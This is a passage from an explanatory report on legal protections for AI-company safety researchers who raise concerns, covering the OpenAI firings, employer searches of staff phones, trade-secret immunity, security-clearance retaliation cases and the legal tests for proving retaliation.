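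Aschenbrenner gave his account two months later. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo describing OpenAI's security as terrible. He sent it to the board after a major security incident, and the company reprimanded him for doing so. He says OpenAI then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had checked the document for sensitive material, and that the company's example of a secret was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. He also said OpenAI called him unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember whom he had sent it to.

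His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him it would not have fired him without the memo. If someone at the company did say this, it is better evidence of retaliation than anything public in the 2026 case, because it directly connects the memo to his dismissal. But there is only his word for it, and OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. The company also disputed his description of its security.

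After Timnit Gebru left Google, her co-leader Margaret Mitchell used automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of how the company had mistreated Gebru, Axios reported at the time. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and said its systems had detected an account copying thousands of files and sharing them with several external accounts. It fired her about five weeks later, in February, citing the removal of confidential documents and of other employees' private data.

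Collecting evidence of discrimination doesn't entitle an employee to take whatever she likes. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court said judges should weigh how she got the documents, what they contained, to whom she gave them and why, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the employer's privacy policy. The private data of other employees that Google mentioned would count against Mitchell on that test. If she sent the files only to herself or a lawyer, that would count in her favour.

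Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". The Aschenbrenner case gives that remark some support, but two episodes are weak evidence of a pattern. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, because much of their field works at non-profits and universities. A company that punished every unauthorised contact would therefore fire a disproportionate number of safety researchers, even if it had nothing against safety work.

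### The case for strict security

OpenAI has reason to worry about espionage. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of planting the device, which was hidden in toilet paper. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. A Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for an AI venture. Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to a request for comment, and no public evidence connects him to the three researchers.

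The design of a frontier model is also worth stealing. Someone who learns a new technique can use it in every model they build afterwards, while stolen weights give them only one model. Anthropic made a similar judgement in October, when it gave METR staff wide access to its systems but told employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI is therefore not unusual in thinking that even a trusted evaluator shouldn't see an architecture.

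Employees themselves had asked for tighter controls. Five people told The Indian Express that staff had complained to executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that some staff concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. In August 2026, according to one source, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

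Companies have also been hiring people to watch for threats from their own staff. OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator in 2024, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company had expanded its security staff and restricted information about some projects to the people working on them. Job advertisements don't show how many such investigators AI companies employ, or how often those investigators look into someone who has raised a safety concern.

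This evidence supports tighter access more strongly than it supports searching phones. An investigator can rely mostly on access logs when only a few named people can see a secret. If hundreds can see it, as OpenAI's staff complained, the investigator is tempted to start with whoever is known to talk to outsiders. At an AI company, those people will often be safety researchers, including some whose job requires such contact. Lax security can therefore make a leak inquiry look like retaliation even when the investigators mean no harm.

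### What an employer may search

The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, not private employers. A company can usually search its own laptops and accounts if its policy tells staff that it may. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee could not keep her emails to her lawyer confidential because she had sent them from a work computer covered by such a policy. The judges compared this to consulting the lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open. An employee who uses a company machine to ask a lawyer about reporting her employer may therefore be unable to keep that conversation confidential.

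Personal phones have more protection. California's constitution gives people a right to privacy that private companies must respect. A court considers whether the employee could reasonably expect privacy and how serious the intrusion was, and weighs this against the company's reasons. Investigating the theft of a valuable secret is a good reason to look at particular messages, but not to read everything on the phone.

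More specifically, Section 980 of the state's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking employees to disclose their personal social media passwords, open those accounts in the employer's presence, or hand over what they contain. Its definition of social media includes text and instant messages, so it probably covers Signal. But it preserves an employer's right to request material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, if the employer uses the material only for that investigation.

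OpenAI could argue that its request fell within this exception, since it suspected a leak to Greenblatt and asked for the chats with Greenblatt. The researchers could reply that the exception lets an employer request relevant messages but not make someone unlock a phone and open an app while investigators watch. The wording allows both readings. The answer matters because the section protects employees from punishment only for refusing an unlawful request. It isn't publicly known whether the investigators told the three that they could refuse, or whether they looked beyond the chats with Greenblatt.

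An employer that relies on consent also has to show that the consent was real. In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (2009), managers used an employee's password to read a private online group where staff complained about work. She had given them the password, but she testified that she thought she would get into trouble if she refused. A jury found that the managers had broken federal law on access to stored messages, and the judge upheld the verdict. That law might not apply to messages an investigator reads on the phone itself, but a jury could still doubt the consent of an at-will employee in a room with security officers, who might also fear getting into trouble for refusing.

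OpenAI itself has objected to a competitor's monitoring of personal messages. Apple sued it in July 2026 over alleged theft of trade secrets, and OpenAI said the case relied on Apple's unauthorised monitoring of an engineer's messages after he had left. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that in a counterclaim of 27 November OpenAI accused Apple of continuing to access former employees' personal devices and accounts. Apple did not immediately comment. OpenAI can fairly distinguish the two situations, because it asked current employees to show it their phones and alleges that Apple looked without permission, but both disputes concern how far a company may search private messages to find a leak.

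### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A worker who reports a problem may have to reveal a trade secret to explain it. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, protects her from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects her if she includes the secret in a court filing made under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation, she may use the secret in that case on similar terms.

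Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. A company that doesn't can still sue the employee for taking its secrets, but it can't recover the extra damages or attorney's fees that the federal trade-secret law would otherwise allow.

The immunity for reporting a suspected violation of law doesn't cover reporting a model design that is dangerous but lawful. It also wouldn't protect an employee who gave a secret to an evaluator such as METR, which is neither an official nor a lawyer, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material. The immunity protects employees from lawsuits and prosecution, but protection from dismissal has to come from one of the whistleblower laws.

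She may also have to prove that she qualifies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of the office. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report unlawful practices. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because nothing yet established what the documents contained or whether he would use all of them for that purpose.

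### Does breaking an information rule rule out retaliation?

OpenAI says publicly that it fired the three for breaking rules about sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The argument that this was not retaliation depends on several claims that need separate support.

OpenAI must have had a rule that covered what the employees did. It says its policies were clear, and a ban on discussing company work through unapproved apps would be ordinary. A company facing lawsuits and official inquiries also has to preserve relevant records, so it has a sound reason to object to disappearing work messages, although OpenAI hasn't publicly given that as its reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley and wants companies to write clear rules for talking to auditors. A company can leave an app unapproved without telling staff that they could be fired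 for using it.

Another requirement is that the three broke the rule. They deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, but this doesn't fully answer the accusation, because someone can break a rule about channels without leaking a secret. Korbak acknowledges that he used Signal with Greenblatt. If OpenAI could prove only the use of Signal, it would have shown a breach of procedure, which is a much weaker reason to fire someone than passing on the design of Astra.

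The breach then has to be the reason OpenAI acted. The company's public account is thinnest on this point. OpenAI gave Wang a reason that its spokeswoman later seemed to play down, told Korbak the problem was how he dealt with people he was assigned to work with, and has not published the findings of its investigation. However, the inquiry began after a real news story about a closely guarded design, and investigators questioned other people too. OpenAI could also have made an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him hoped it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia". Such an investigation would be unfair, but it wouldn't be retaliation.

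A confidentiality policy must be lawful as applied, so a company can't enforce it against someone for making a report that SB 53 protects, such as one to the state Attorney General. This helps the three very little, because none of them is known to have gone to an official before the dismissals, and SB 53 doesn't protect what an employee tells an evaluator.

Even if all these claims are true, a breach gives an employer a possible lawful reason for firing someone, but it doesn't show that this reason was the real one or the only one. Suppose that ten engineers break a rule against discussing work on Signal, and the company fires only one of them, because she complained to the board.

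The critics' argument also has a gap, because a company can agree to share information through an approved process and still forbid employees to choose for themselves what to share. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The timing looks bad, as the company's president had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days earlier. But whether the firings contradicted the promise depends on whether the three employees stayed within the permission they had, which Koch and the co-authors can't know either.

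The three would also have to show that the law protected what they said. Their best argument under California law is probably that Balesni and Korbak reported a catastrophic danger internally, to people with authority to correct it. That argument requires that the two were responsible for managing such risks, which seems likely, and that they had reasonable cause to think the loss of readable reasoning created a specific and substantial danger, which is harder to show. Wang signed a letter calling for an international slowdown, which is closer to a political opinion than to a report of danger. A separate California law against punishing employees for political activity might help her.

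### What would settle the dispute

On the public evidence, OpenAI has not shown that it had a good reason to fire the three, and they have not shown that it had an unlawful one. The following records would decide most of the question:

- **The policy and the permissions.** The text of the rule, and what OpenAI told Balesni and Korbak about dealing with Greenblatt and METR. Written approval to use Signal would badly damage the company's case. A written warning against it would help the company a great deal.
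- **The messages.** Copies may survive in screenshots, on backups or on Greenblatt's phone. A single message describing Astra's architecture would support OpenAI's account. If the messages contain only what METR needed for its inquiry, they would support Korbak's.
- **The access logs.** These would show whether the three had opened the documents behind The Information's story, and how many other people had.
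- **The mailbox records.** Wang's request to lose access, her report of the mistake and the log of every email she opened should show whether it was one accident or a habit.
- **The treatment of others.** If OpenAI found colleagues using Signal with outsiders and only warned them, it would need to explain why it fired these three.
- **The decision.** Emails from September would show who proposed the dismissals, when, and whether that person had been on the other side of the argument about monitoring or METR's access. An email proposing to get rid of one of them before the leak would be close to decisive.

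OpenAI presumably has most of this. The House Democrats' letter isn't a subpoena, so it can't force the company to hand it over. Democrats will control the House committees from January 2027, however, and could issue a subpoena then. Any of the three who sued could ask a court for the same records, unless they had agreed to private arbitration, where access to documents is usually narrower and the public might never see the result.

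## Security clearances and government vetting as pressure

The researchers OpenAI fired can sue the company and ask a court for its records. A worker has much less recourse if she loses her job because the government suspended the security clearance that made her eligible to see classified information. Her employer can say it had no choice, and courts rarely ask whether the officials had a good reason.

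Most AI research doesn't require a clearance, but more AI staff are likely to need one as their companies take on military work. Four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies in May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

### How a worker gets a clearance and loses it

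An engineer can apply for a security clearance only if an agency or an approved contractor sponsors her for work that requires one. She fills in a long form about her past jobs, travel, debts, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record. For most Pentagon contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then checks records and interviews people who know her. Officials judge the results against 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and the handling of protected information. They may approve her only if access is clearly consistent with national security, so any serious doubt counts against her.

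The government keeps checking an employee after it grants her a security clearance, partly through automatic searches of police and credit records. Her employer must also report adverse information about her. A review can therefore begin with an arrest, an unpaid debt or a report from the manager she has criticised.

A contractor's employee usually loses a clearance in these steps:

1. The agency suspends her access. It can do this at once, before any hearing.
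2. If it intends to revoke the clearance, it sends her a written statement of reasons.
3. She answers in writing and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.
4. The judge decides whether her access is clearly consistent with the national interest, and the losing side can appeal to a board.

Contractors' employees can get a hearing over their clearances largely because of William Greene, an engineer and executive at a company that made equipment for the armed forces. His employer dismissed him in 1953 because the Navy had withdrawn his clearance, partly on the word of informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower created a hearing process the next year. The process doesn't help much while a clearance is suspended, because the suspension comes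 before the hearing and can last a long time.

Suspending a contractor's security clearance can end her job without the agency telling her employer to fire her. The agency only has to tell the company that she may not see classified material. The company must then take her off classified work, and if it has no other work for her, it may put her on unpaid leave or let her go. If she complains, the agency can say that it only restricted her access, while the company can point to the rules it had to follow.

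Losing a clearance is a more convincing reason for dismissal at a firm where every job is classified than at an AI company, where most jobs are not. If a researcher who lost her clearance could easily have returned to unclassified work, an AI company would need another reason to justify firing her.

### Why courts rarely review the decision

The leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), arose from a clearance denial unrelated to whistleblowing. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, two earlier gun convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy removed him.

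Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who lose their jobs. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and followed the required procedure, and whether a transfer to a non-sensitive job was feasible.

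Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance. Granting one is a prediction about what a person might do, and officials can refuse for reasons that are not the applicant's fault, such as close relatives in a hostile country. He thought experts in protecting secrets should make that prediction. The standards of proof also conflicted, because the board asks whether the evidence makes the agency's case more likely than not, while clearance officials are supposed to refuse when in doubt. If the board applied its own standard, it would force agencies to trust people they had doubts about.

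Courts usually presume that they may review an agency's actions, but *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog, holds that this presumption "runs aground" on national security. Many judges have since applied the ruling well beyond the board. In OpenJurist's *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a defence contractor's employee asked for an order to stop the revocation of her clearance. The trial judge decided that he had no power to review the revocation, and the federal appeals court that covers California agreed in 1990. In April 2026 another appeals court rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). That court held that *Egan* limits what judges may review but doesn't remove their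 power to hear the case.

These rulings especially disadvantage whistleblowers because a retaliation case depends on motive. A worker would normally try to show that the stated reason is a pretext by arguing that it is false or weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”* (2012) quotes a judge who explained that he could not decide whether an agency had acted on real security concerns or on unconstitutional grounds without reviewing the merits, which *Egan* forbids unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

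Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that officials and scholars have read the case too broadly. The court had to decide what Congress had intended in a statute, and he thinks it strayed from that question when it discussed the president's constitutional powers. If he is right, Congress could let judges examine whether officials had punished a whistleblower. The strongest objection is that a judge's mistake could put a spy back at work, but a court could avoid much of that danger by ordering back pay without restoring access.

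Judges have also made some exceptions. A few months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee pursue constitutional claims over his dismissal. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court held that an FBI employee could sue over a security investigation if colleagues had started it by knowingly making a false report in order to discriminate or retaliate. The judges reasoned that a jury could decide such a claim without second-guessing the security office. The employee eventually lost because he could not prove that his colleagues knew the report was false. Suing on this theory is harder when a manager has exaggerated a real incident than when the manager has made one up.

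### Protections inside the government

Courts seldom help, so the main protections depend on the government investigating itself. Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in October 2012, forbids officials from punishing someone for a protected disclosure by interfering with their access to classified information. It also requires agencies to let their inspector general, an internal watchdog, review claims of such retaliation.

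Since 2014, Section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the US Code has forbidden officials to take or threaten any action over an employee's clearance in retaliation for a lawful report of certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee can report to a supervisor or an inspector general, among others, but not to a newspaper. In 2018 Congress extended the protection to contractors' employees.

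A worker who has lost a clearance can appeal within the agency. If her report contributed to the decision, she should win unless the agency shows that it would have made the same decision without the report. But the reviewers must give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat, so an official who describes a plausible security risk has a considerable advantage. A worker who wins can receive back pay and other compensation. The statute doesn't give her a right to sue over the merits of the clearance decision.

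If officials suspend an employee's security clearance without revoking it, she must wait a year before she can appeal, and the agency head can extend that period to prevent imminent harm to national security. A long suspension can cost her her savings or lead her to resign, so an official who wants to punish her may do most of the damage before she can appeal.

After the agency's process ends, an employee can ask for an external review panel. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community chairs it and chooses two other inspectors general, excluding the one who already reviewed the case. The chair can decline to convene a panel. If the panel finds retaliation, it can only recommend a remedy, and the agency's head has 90 days to report what the agency has done.

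Few figures exist on how often these appeals succeed. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unfinished official study of 190 retaliation claims at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the worker in only one case, which took 742 days. The claims covered all kinds of retaliation, and some were surely weak, but a success rate of about 0.5% would be surprisingly low even if most were weak.

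GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that four people with FBI whistleblower complaints had alleged retaliation through a security clearance between 2018 and 2023. That count may leave out employees who didn't know they could ask the Inspector General to review such a claim, since GAO also found that the mandatory training didn't mention these reviews.

### The two contractor statutes

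Most AI workers with clearances work for private companies, so they also need protection from their employers. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code forbids federal contractors to fire, demote or otherwise discriminate against a worker for making certain reports. Section 4701 of Title 10 does much the same for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both cover reports of mismanaged contracts, wasted money, lawbreaking related to a contract, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

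An employee of a government contractor can report to Congress, an inspector general, the official who oversees the contract, a law enforcement agency, a court, or someone at the company responsible for investigating misconduct. If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief or hasn't decided after 210 days, the employee can sue and ask for a jury. An arbitration agreement signed before the dispute can't waive this right.

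These statutes could help the researcher who believes that her company's next model will be impossible to monitor. If the company holds a federal contract, they might protect her when she reports the danger to a manager, even if nobody has broken a law and she doesn't work on a safety team. The company would argue that Congress wanted to protect federal spending, not to regulate a commercial product unrelated to the contract. The wording favours her, because it requires some other kinds of report to relate to a contract but doesn't require this for reports of danger. Nobody appears to have tested the argument against an AI company.

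Both statutes protect workers less when a clearance is involved. They generally exclude reports about intelligence agencies' activities and about anything the worker discovered while serving such an agency. They also forbid a contractor to retaliate at an official's request, unless the request is an order that is within the official's authority and leaves the company no discretion. An instruction to bar someone from classified material would often fit that exception. At Hanford, Walter Tamosaitis's employer could not claim to be obeying such an order, because Bechtel was a private customer.

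A worker who loses her clearance and then her job may be able to complain to the government about the clearance, but a court probably won't review whether that decision was justified. She may also be able to sue the company over the job, but it will argue that she lost the job because she lost the clearance. Her best evidence against the company would be that it started the clearance review or refused to give her unclassified work that was available.

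### James Doyle at Los Alamos

James Doyle was a political scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a private contractor ran for the Energy Department. In February 2013 he published an essay in the journal *Survival* arguing for eliminating nuclear weapons. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported the next year that the laboratory had cleared the essay before publication but later decided that it contained classified information. By Doyle's account, the laboratory restricted his access to secrets and inspected his home computer. The laboratory ended his job in July 2014, after 17 years. It said that it was laying him off for budget reasons and that the essay was not a factor.

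The change of mind about the essay is the most suspicious part of the story. The institution that disliked his argument also decided whether he had revealed any secrets. Reviewers do sometimes miss a secret, and a laboratory that finds one in print has to respond. But outsiders can't easily check whether this one did, because the laboratory would have to point out the secret to defend itself. OpenAI has much the same difficulty explaining what its three researchers shared.

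Doyle is a whistleblower only in a loose sense, because he publicly disagreed with a policy that successive presidents had supported and did not report misconduct at the laboratory. The contractor statutes would probably not have protected him even if the essay was the reason he lost his job, because an academic journal is not among the recipients they list.

### The FBI suspensions

The fullest public account of how suspending a security clearance can hurt an employee comes from Horowitz (2024), the Justice Department's Inspector General at the time, in *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections*. He began looking into the suspension process after employees complained that the department had suspended their clearances because they had reported wrongdoing.

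Every FBI employee must hold a Top Secret clearance. When the FBI suspends a clearance, it also suspends the employee without pay and bars her from its buildings until it finishes its review. By contrast, Egan, whose case gave agencies broad discretion over clearances, stayed on full pay until the Navy removed him.

The FBI told Horowitz that over five years it had suspended 106 employees' clearances for at least six months. These suspensions lasted an average of 527 days before the FBI made a decision or the employee left. That doesn't include the time needed to obtain the evidence, ask the FBI to reconsider and get an answer. In one case the FBI took 15 months to revoke a man's clearance and four more to give him the information behind the decision. He had gone more than two years without pay, and his request for reconsideration was still pending.

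Department policy let employees take a retaliation claim to the Inspector General only after the revocation had become final, even though section 3341 allows an appeal once a suspension has lasted a year. The department also had no process for keeping whistleblowers employed during the review where practicable, as the statute requires. Horowitz warned that somebody could misuse the system by suspending an employee's clearance to make her resign.

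The FBI answered that alternatives to unpaid suspension would be hard to find for people without a clearance, which is a fair point at an agency where every job requires one. The Drug Enforcement Administration, another part of the department, noted that suspended employees still have "government employment status." That may be formally correct, but the status is of little use to someone who has gone a year without pay.

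Horowitz didn't decide whether any individual complaint was true. The length of the delays doesn't show that the FBI intended to punish anyone, since the 106 employees included people who had never alleged retaliation, and some reviews took longer because of separate misconduct investigations. The department accepted all his recommendations and updated its policy in July 2024, but GAO found that the policy still needed changes to ensure that employees received a remedy when the Inspector General upheld their claims.

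The best-known complaints were politically contentious. In May 2023 House Republicans accused the FBI of retaliating against two special agents, Stephen Friend and Garret O'Boyle, and a staff operations specialist, Marcus Allen, according to The Daily Signal. O'Boyle said his unpaid suspension had left his family effectively homeless. But the FBI told Congress that it had revoked Friend's clearance because he refused to take part in an operation against a suspect in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and Allen's because he had expressed sympathy for people who broke into the building.

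About a year later the FBI restored Allen's clearance, as Chen and Schweller reported in *FBI Reinstates Security Clearance of Agent Who Testified before Congress* (June 2024). The reversal makes the original revocation look doubtful, though an agency can change its mind about a risk without having acted from a bad motive. His lawyer said that Allen's complaint had partly prompted Horowitz's memorandum. Allen had to wait more than two years for the reinstatement, even with the support of a lawyer and members of Congress.

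### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

In 2025 President Trump openly used security clearances against named opponents. Chris Krebs led the government's cybersecurity agency until November 2020, when Trump fired him after he publicly defended the security of that year's election. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs still held and told officials to investigate his time in government. In the order, Trump accused Krebs of abusing his position and suppressing conservative views.

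The order also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, until officials had reviewed them. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it didn't expect the order to affect its business materially. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the matter himself without involving the company. No court appears to have ruled on the order.

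Trump also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, who had not defended the election and whom nobody has accused of wrongdoing. This gave the company a reason to want Krebs gone, though Trump had not asked it to dismiss him. SentinelOne could withstand this because few of its staff were affected. A company that depended on classified contracts would have found it much harder to keep an employee who put other employees' access at risk.

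### Mark Zaid's lawsuit

Mark Zaid is a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint about Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and 14 other people, as PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) reported. The 14 included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

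Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali barred the government from applying the order to him. Ali called the order "retribution" against a lawyer for representing clients who had complained about the government (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance*, 2025). The administration said it would obey during its appeal, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke his clearance again for new reasons (Law360, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*).

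An appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard Zaid's case on 14 May 2026. Much of the argument was about whether judges could consider it. Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reported that Zaid's lawyer relied on how unusual the decision was. He said that in earlier cases an agency had begun a review and weighed the evidence, whereas here the president had started with the result, and Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal.

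The government's lawyer told the judges that a president could revoke someone's clearance because of race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and that courts could not review the decision, according to Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. He said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, Law&Crime reported in *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. The hearing also covered orders against four law firms. No decision on Zaid's appeal appears to be public. On 19 November, a lawyer for the firms was still discussing what would happen if the court divided over their cases, according to Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*.

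Even a victory for Zaid might not help many whistleblowers. His argument depends on an open, personal decision made with almost no process. An official who wanted to punish an employee quietly would follow the normal steps and record a plausible concern, and her case would then look like the ones that courts already refuse to hear. If Zaid loses, whistleblowers with classified complaints may find it harder to get advice, because a lawyer generally needs a clearance to see the classified part of a case.

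### What this could mean at an AI company

There is no publicly documented case in which officials or an employer used a clearance review against an AI company employee over a safety concern. The closest recent dispute is over the three OpenAI dismissals, and neither KJZZ nor the other published accounts mention a clearance. Such a case could still have happened, because agencies don't normally announce reviews of individuals. For now, the risk is an inference from what has happened elsewhere.

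Retaliation through a clearance would most likely start with a leak investigation. The clearance guideline on protected information covers a company's proprietary information as well as government secrets. Suppose a researcher with a clearance discusses her company's model with an outside evaluator, and the company's insider-risk team concludes that she said too much. The company would probably have to report this to the government, which could suspend her clearance while it investigated. She might then lose government work at her next job too, even if the accusation was wrong. The company's treatment of colleagues with similar lapses would help show whether it investigated and reported her as punishment.

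Two recent proposals would involve the government more in decisions about AI staff. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't define the phrase, which could mean advising companies on how to check job applicants or telling them what an agency knows about a particular researcher.

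There are good reasons for such help, because an AI company can't search intelligence files and a foreign government might well try to place someone on its staff. But a person whom an agency quietly described as a risk might never learn why she lost a job or a promotion. If she had no clearance, she also wouldn't have the appeals that come with one. By its own terms, the memorandum creates no enforceable rights, and participation is voluntary, so a lot would depend on what each company agreed to.

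The other proposal is S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2026. It would cover AI suppliers with Pentagon contracts totalling at least $100 million, if they had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. These suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff and guard against insider threats. They would also have to report known or suspected espionage, theft, sabotage and unauthorised access to their models, and would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that posed an acute national security risk.

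The bill could both help and harm whistleblowers. A company that received an internal warning about a dangerous model might have to pass it on within three days, so a manager could no longer suppress it. But the company might also report the person who gave the warning if it believed she had opened files without permission. The news coverage doesn't mention any safeguard against this, though section 4701 would still protect her from reprisals by a Pentagon contractor.

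The government can also remove people's access to AI without reviewing them individually. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

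Anthropic's foreign staff lost access because of their nationality, and the company could do little about it. Nobody has suggested that the department wanted to punish them for raising concerns, but the episode shows how quickly an export rule can stop someone from doing her job. Safety staff may be particularly exposed, because testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack can itself release controlled information to the person running the test. If the government restored access person by person, a company would have to choose whom to sponsor, and it could leave out a critic without giving a reason. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a published framework based on the risk each role presents. Written criteria would also make it easier to notice when a company treated one employee differently.

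In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the alleged target was a company rather than an employee. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the results differed partly because the law behind the August ruling requires a bad motive, while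 the appeals court decided that the other law requires only a reasonable concern about risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Anthropic could at least make the government defend its reasons in court, which an engineer with a suspended clearance usually can't do.

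## Proving that a safety report caused the punishment

An employee who gets her case into court still has to prove that her report helped cause the punishment. This is difficult because it depends on what a manager was thinking, and few managers put that in writing as plainly as Bechtel's project director did at Hanford. The outcome often depends on which side has to prove what, and how strong the proof must be.

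Suppose an AI company in California skips a safety test that it promised in its published framework. An engineer reports this to her manager, who fires her 60 days later. The company cites a poor performance review from the previous year, the only one she has ever had. Her report was protected, because breaking the framework breaks state law, and the manager had read it. The only dispute is whether the report caused the firing.

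The company may have fired her for the report and used the review as a pretext, or it may have fired her for weak work and the timing was a coincidence. The manager may also have already doubted her work but would not have fired her without the report. The legal tests differ most in how they treat that mixture of reasons.

### The three-step test

American courts have long decided such claims with a test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a job-discrimination case. Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, a unanimous opinion of the California Supreme Court, describes how the state's courts applied it to whistleblowers:

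1. The employee shows that she made a protected report, that the employer then took an adverse action, and that there was some link between them.
2. The employer offers evidence of a lawful reason. It doesn't have to prove that this was the real one.
3. The employee must prove that the stated reason was a pretext for retaliation.

The engineer would probably pass the first step, because 60 days is a short gap and her manager knew about the report. The company would then cite her poor review as its reason for firing her. At the third step she would need more than the dates, because a California appeals court held in *Arteaga v. Brink's* (2008) that timing alone could not show pretext once the employer had offered evidence of a lawful reason. She could look for colleagues who kept their jobs after one poor review, a company policy that requires a warning before dismissal, or a pay rise she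 received after the review. If she found nothing like this, a judge could end the case before trial.

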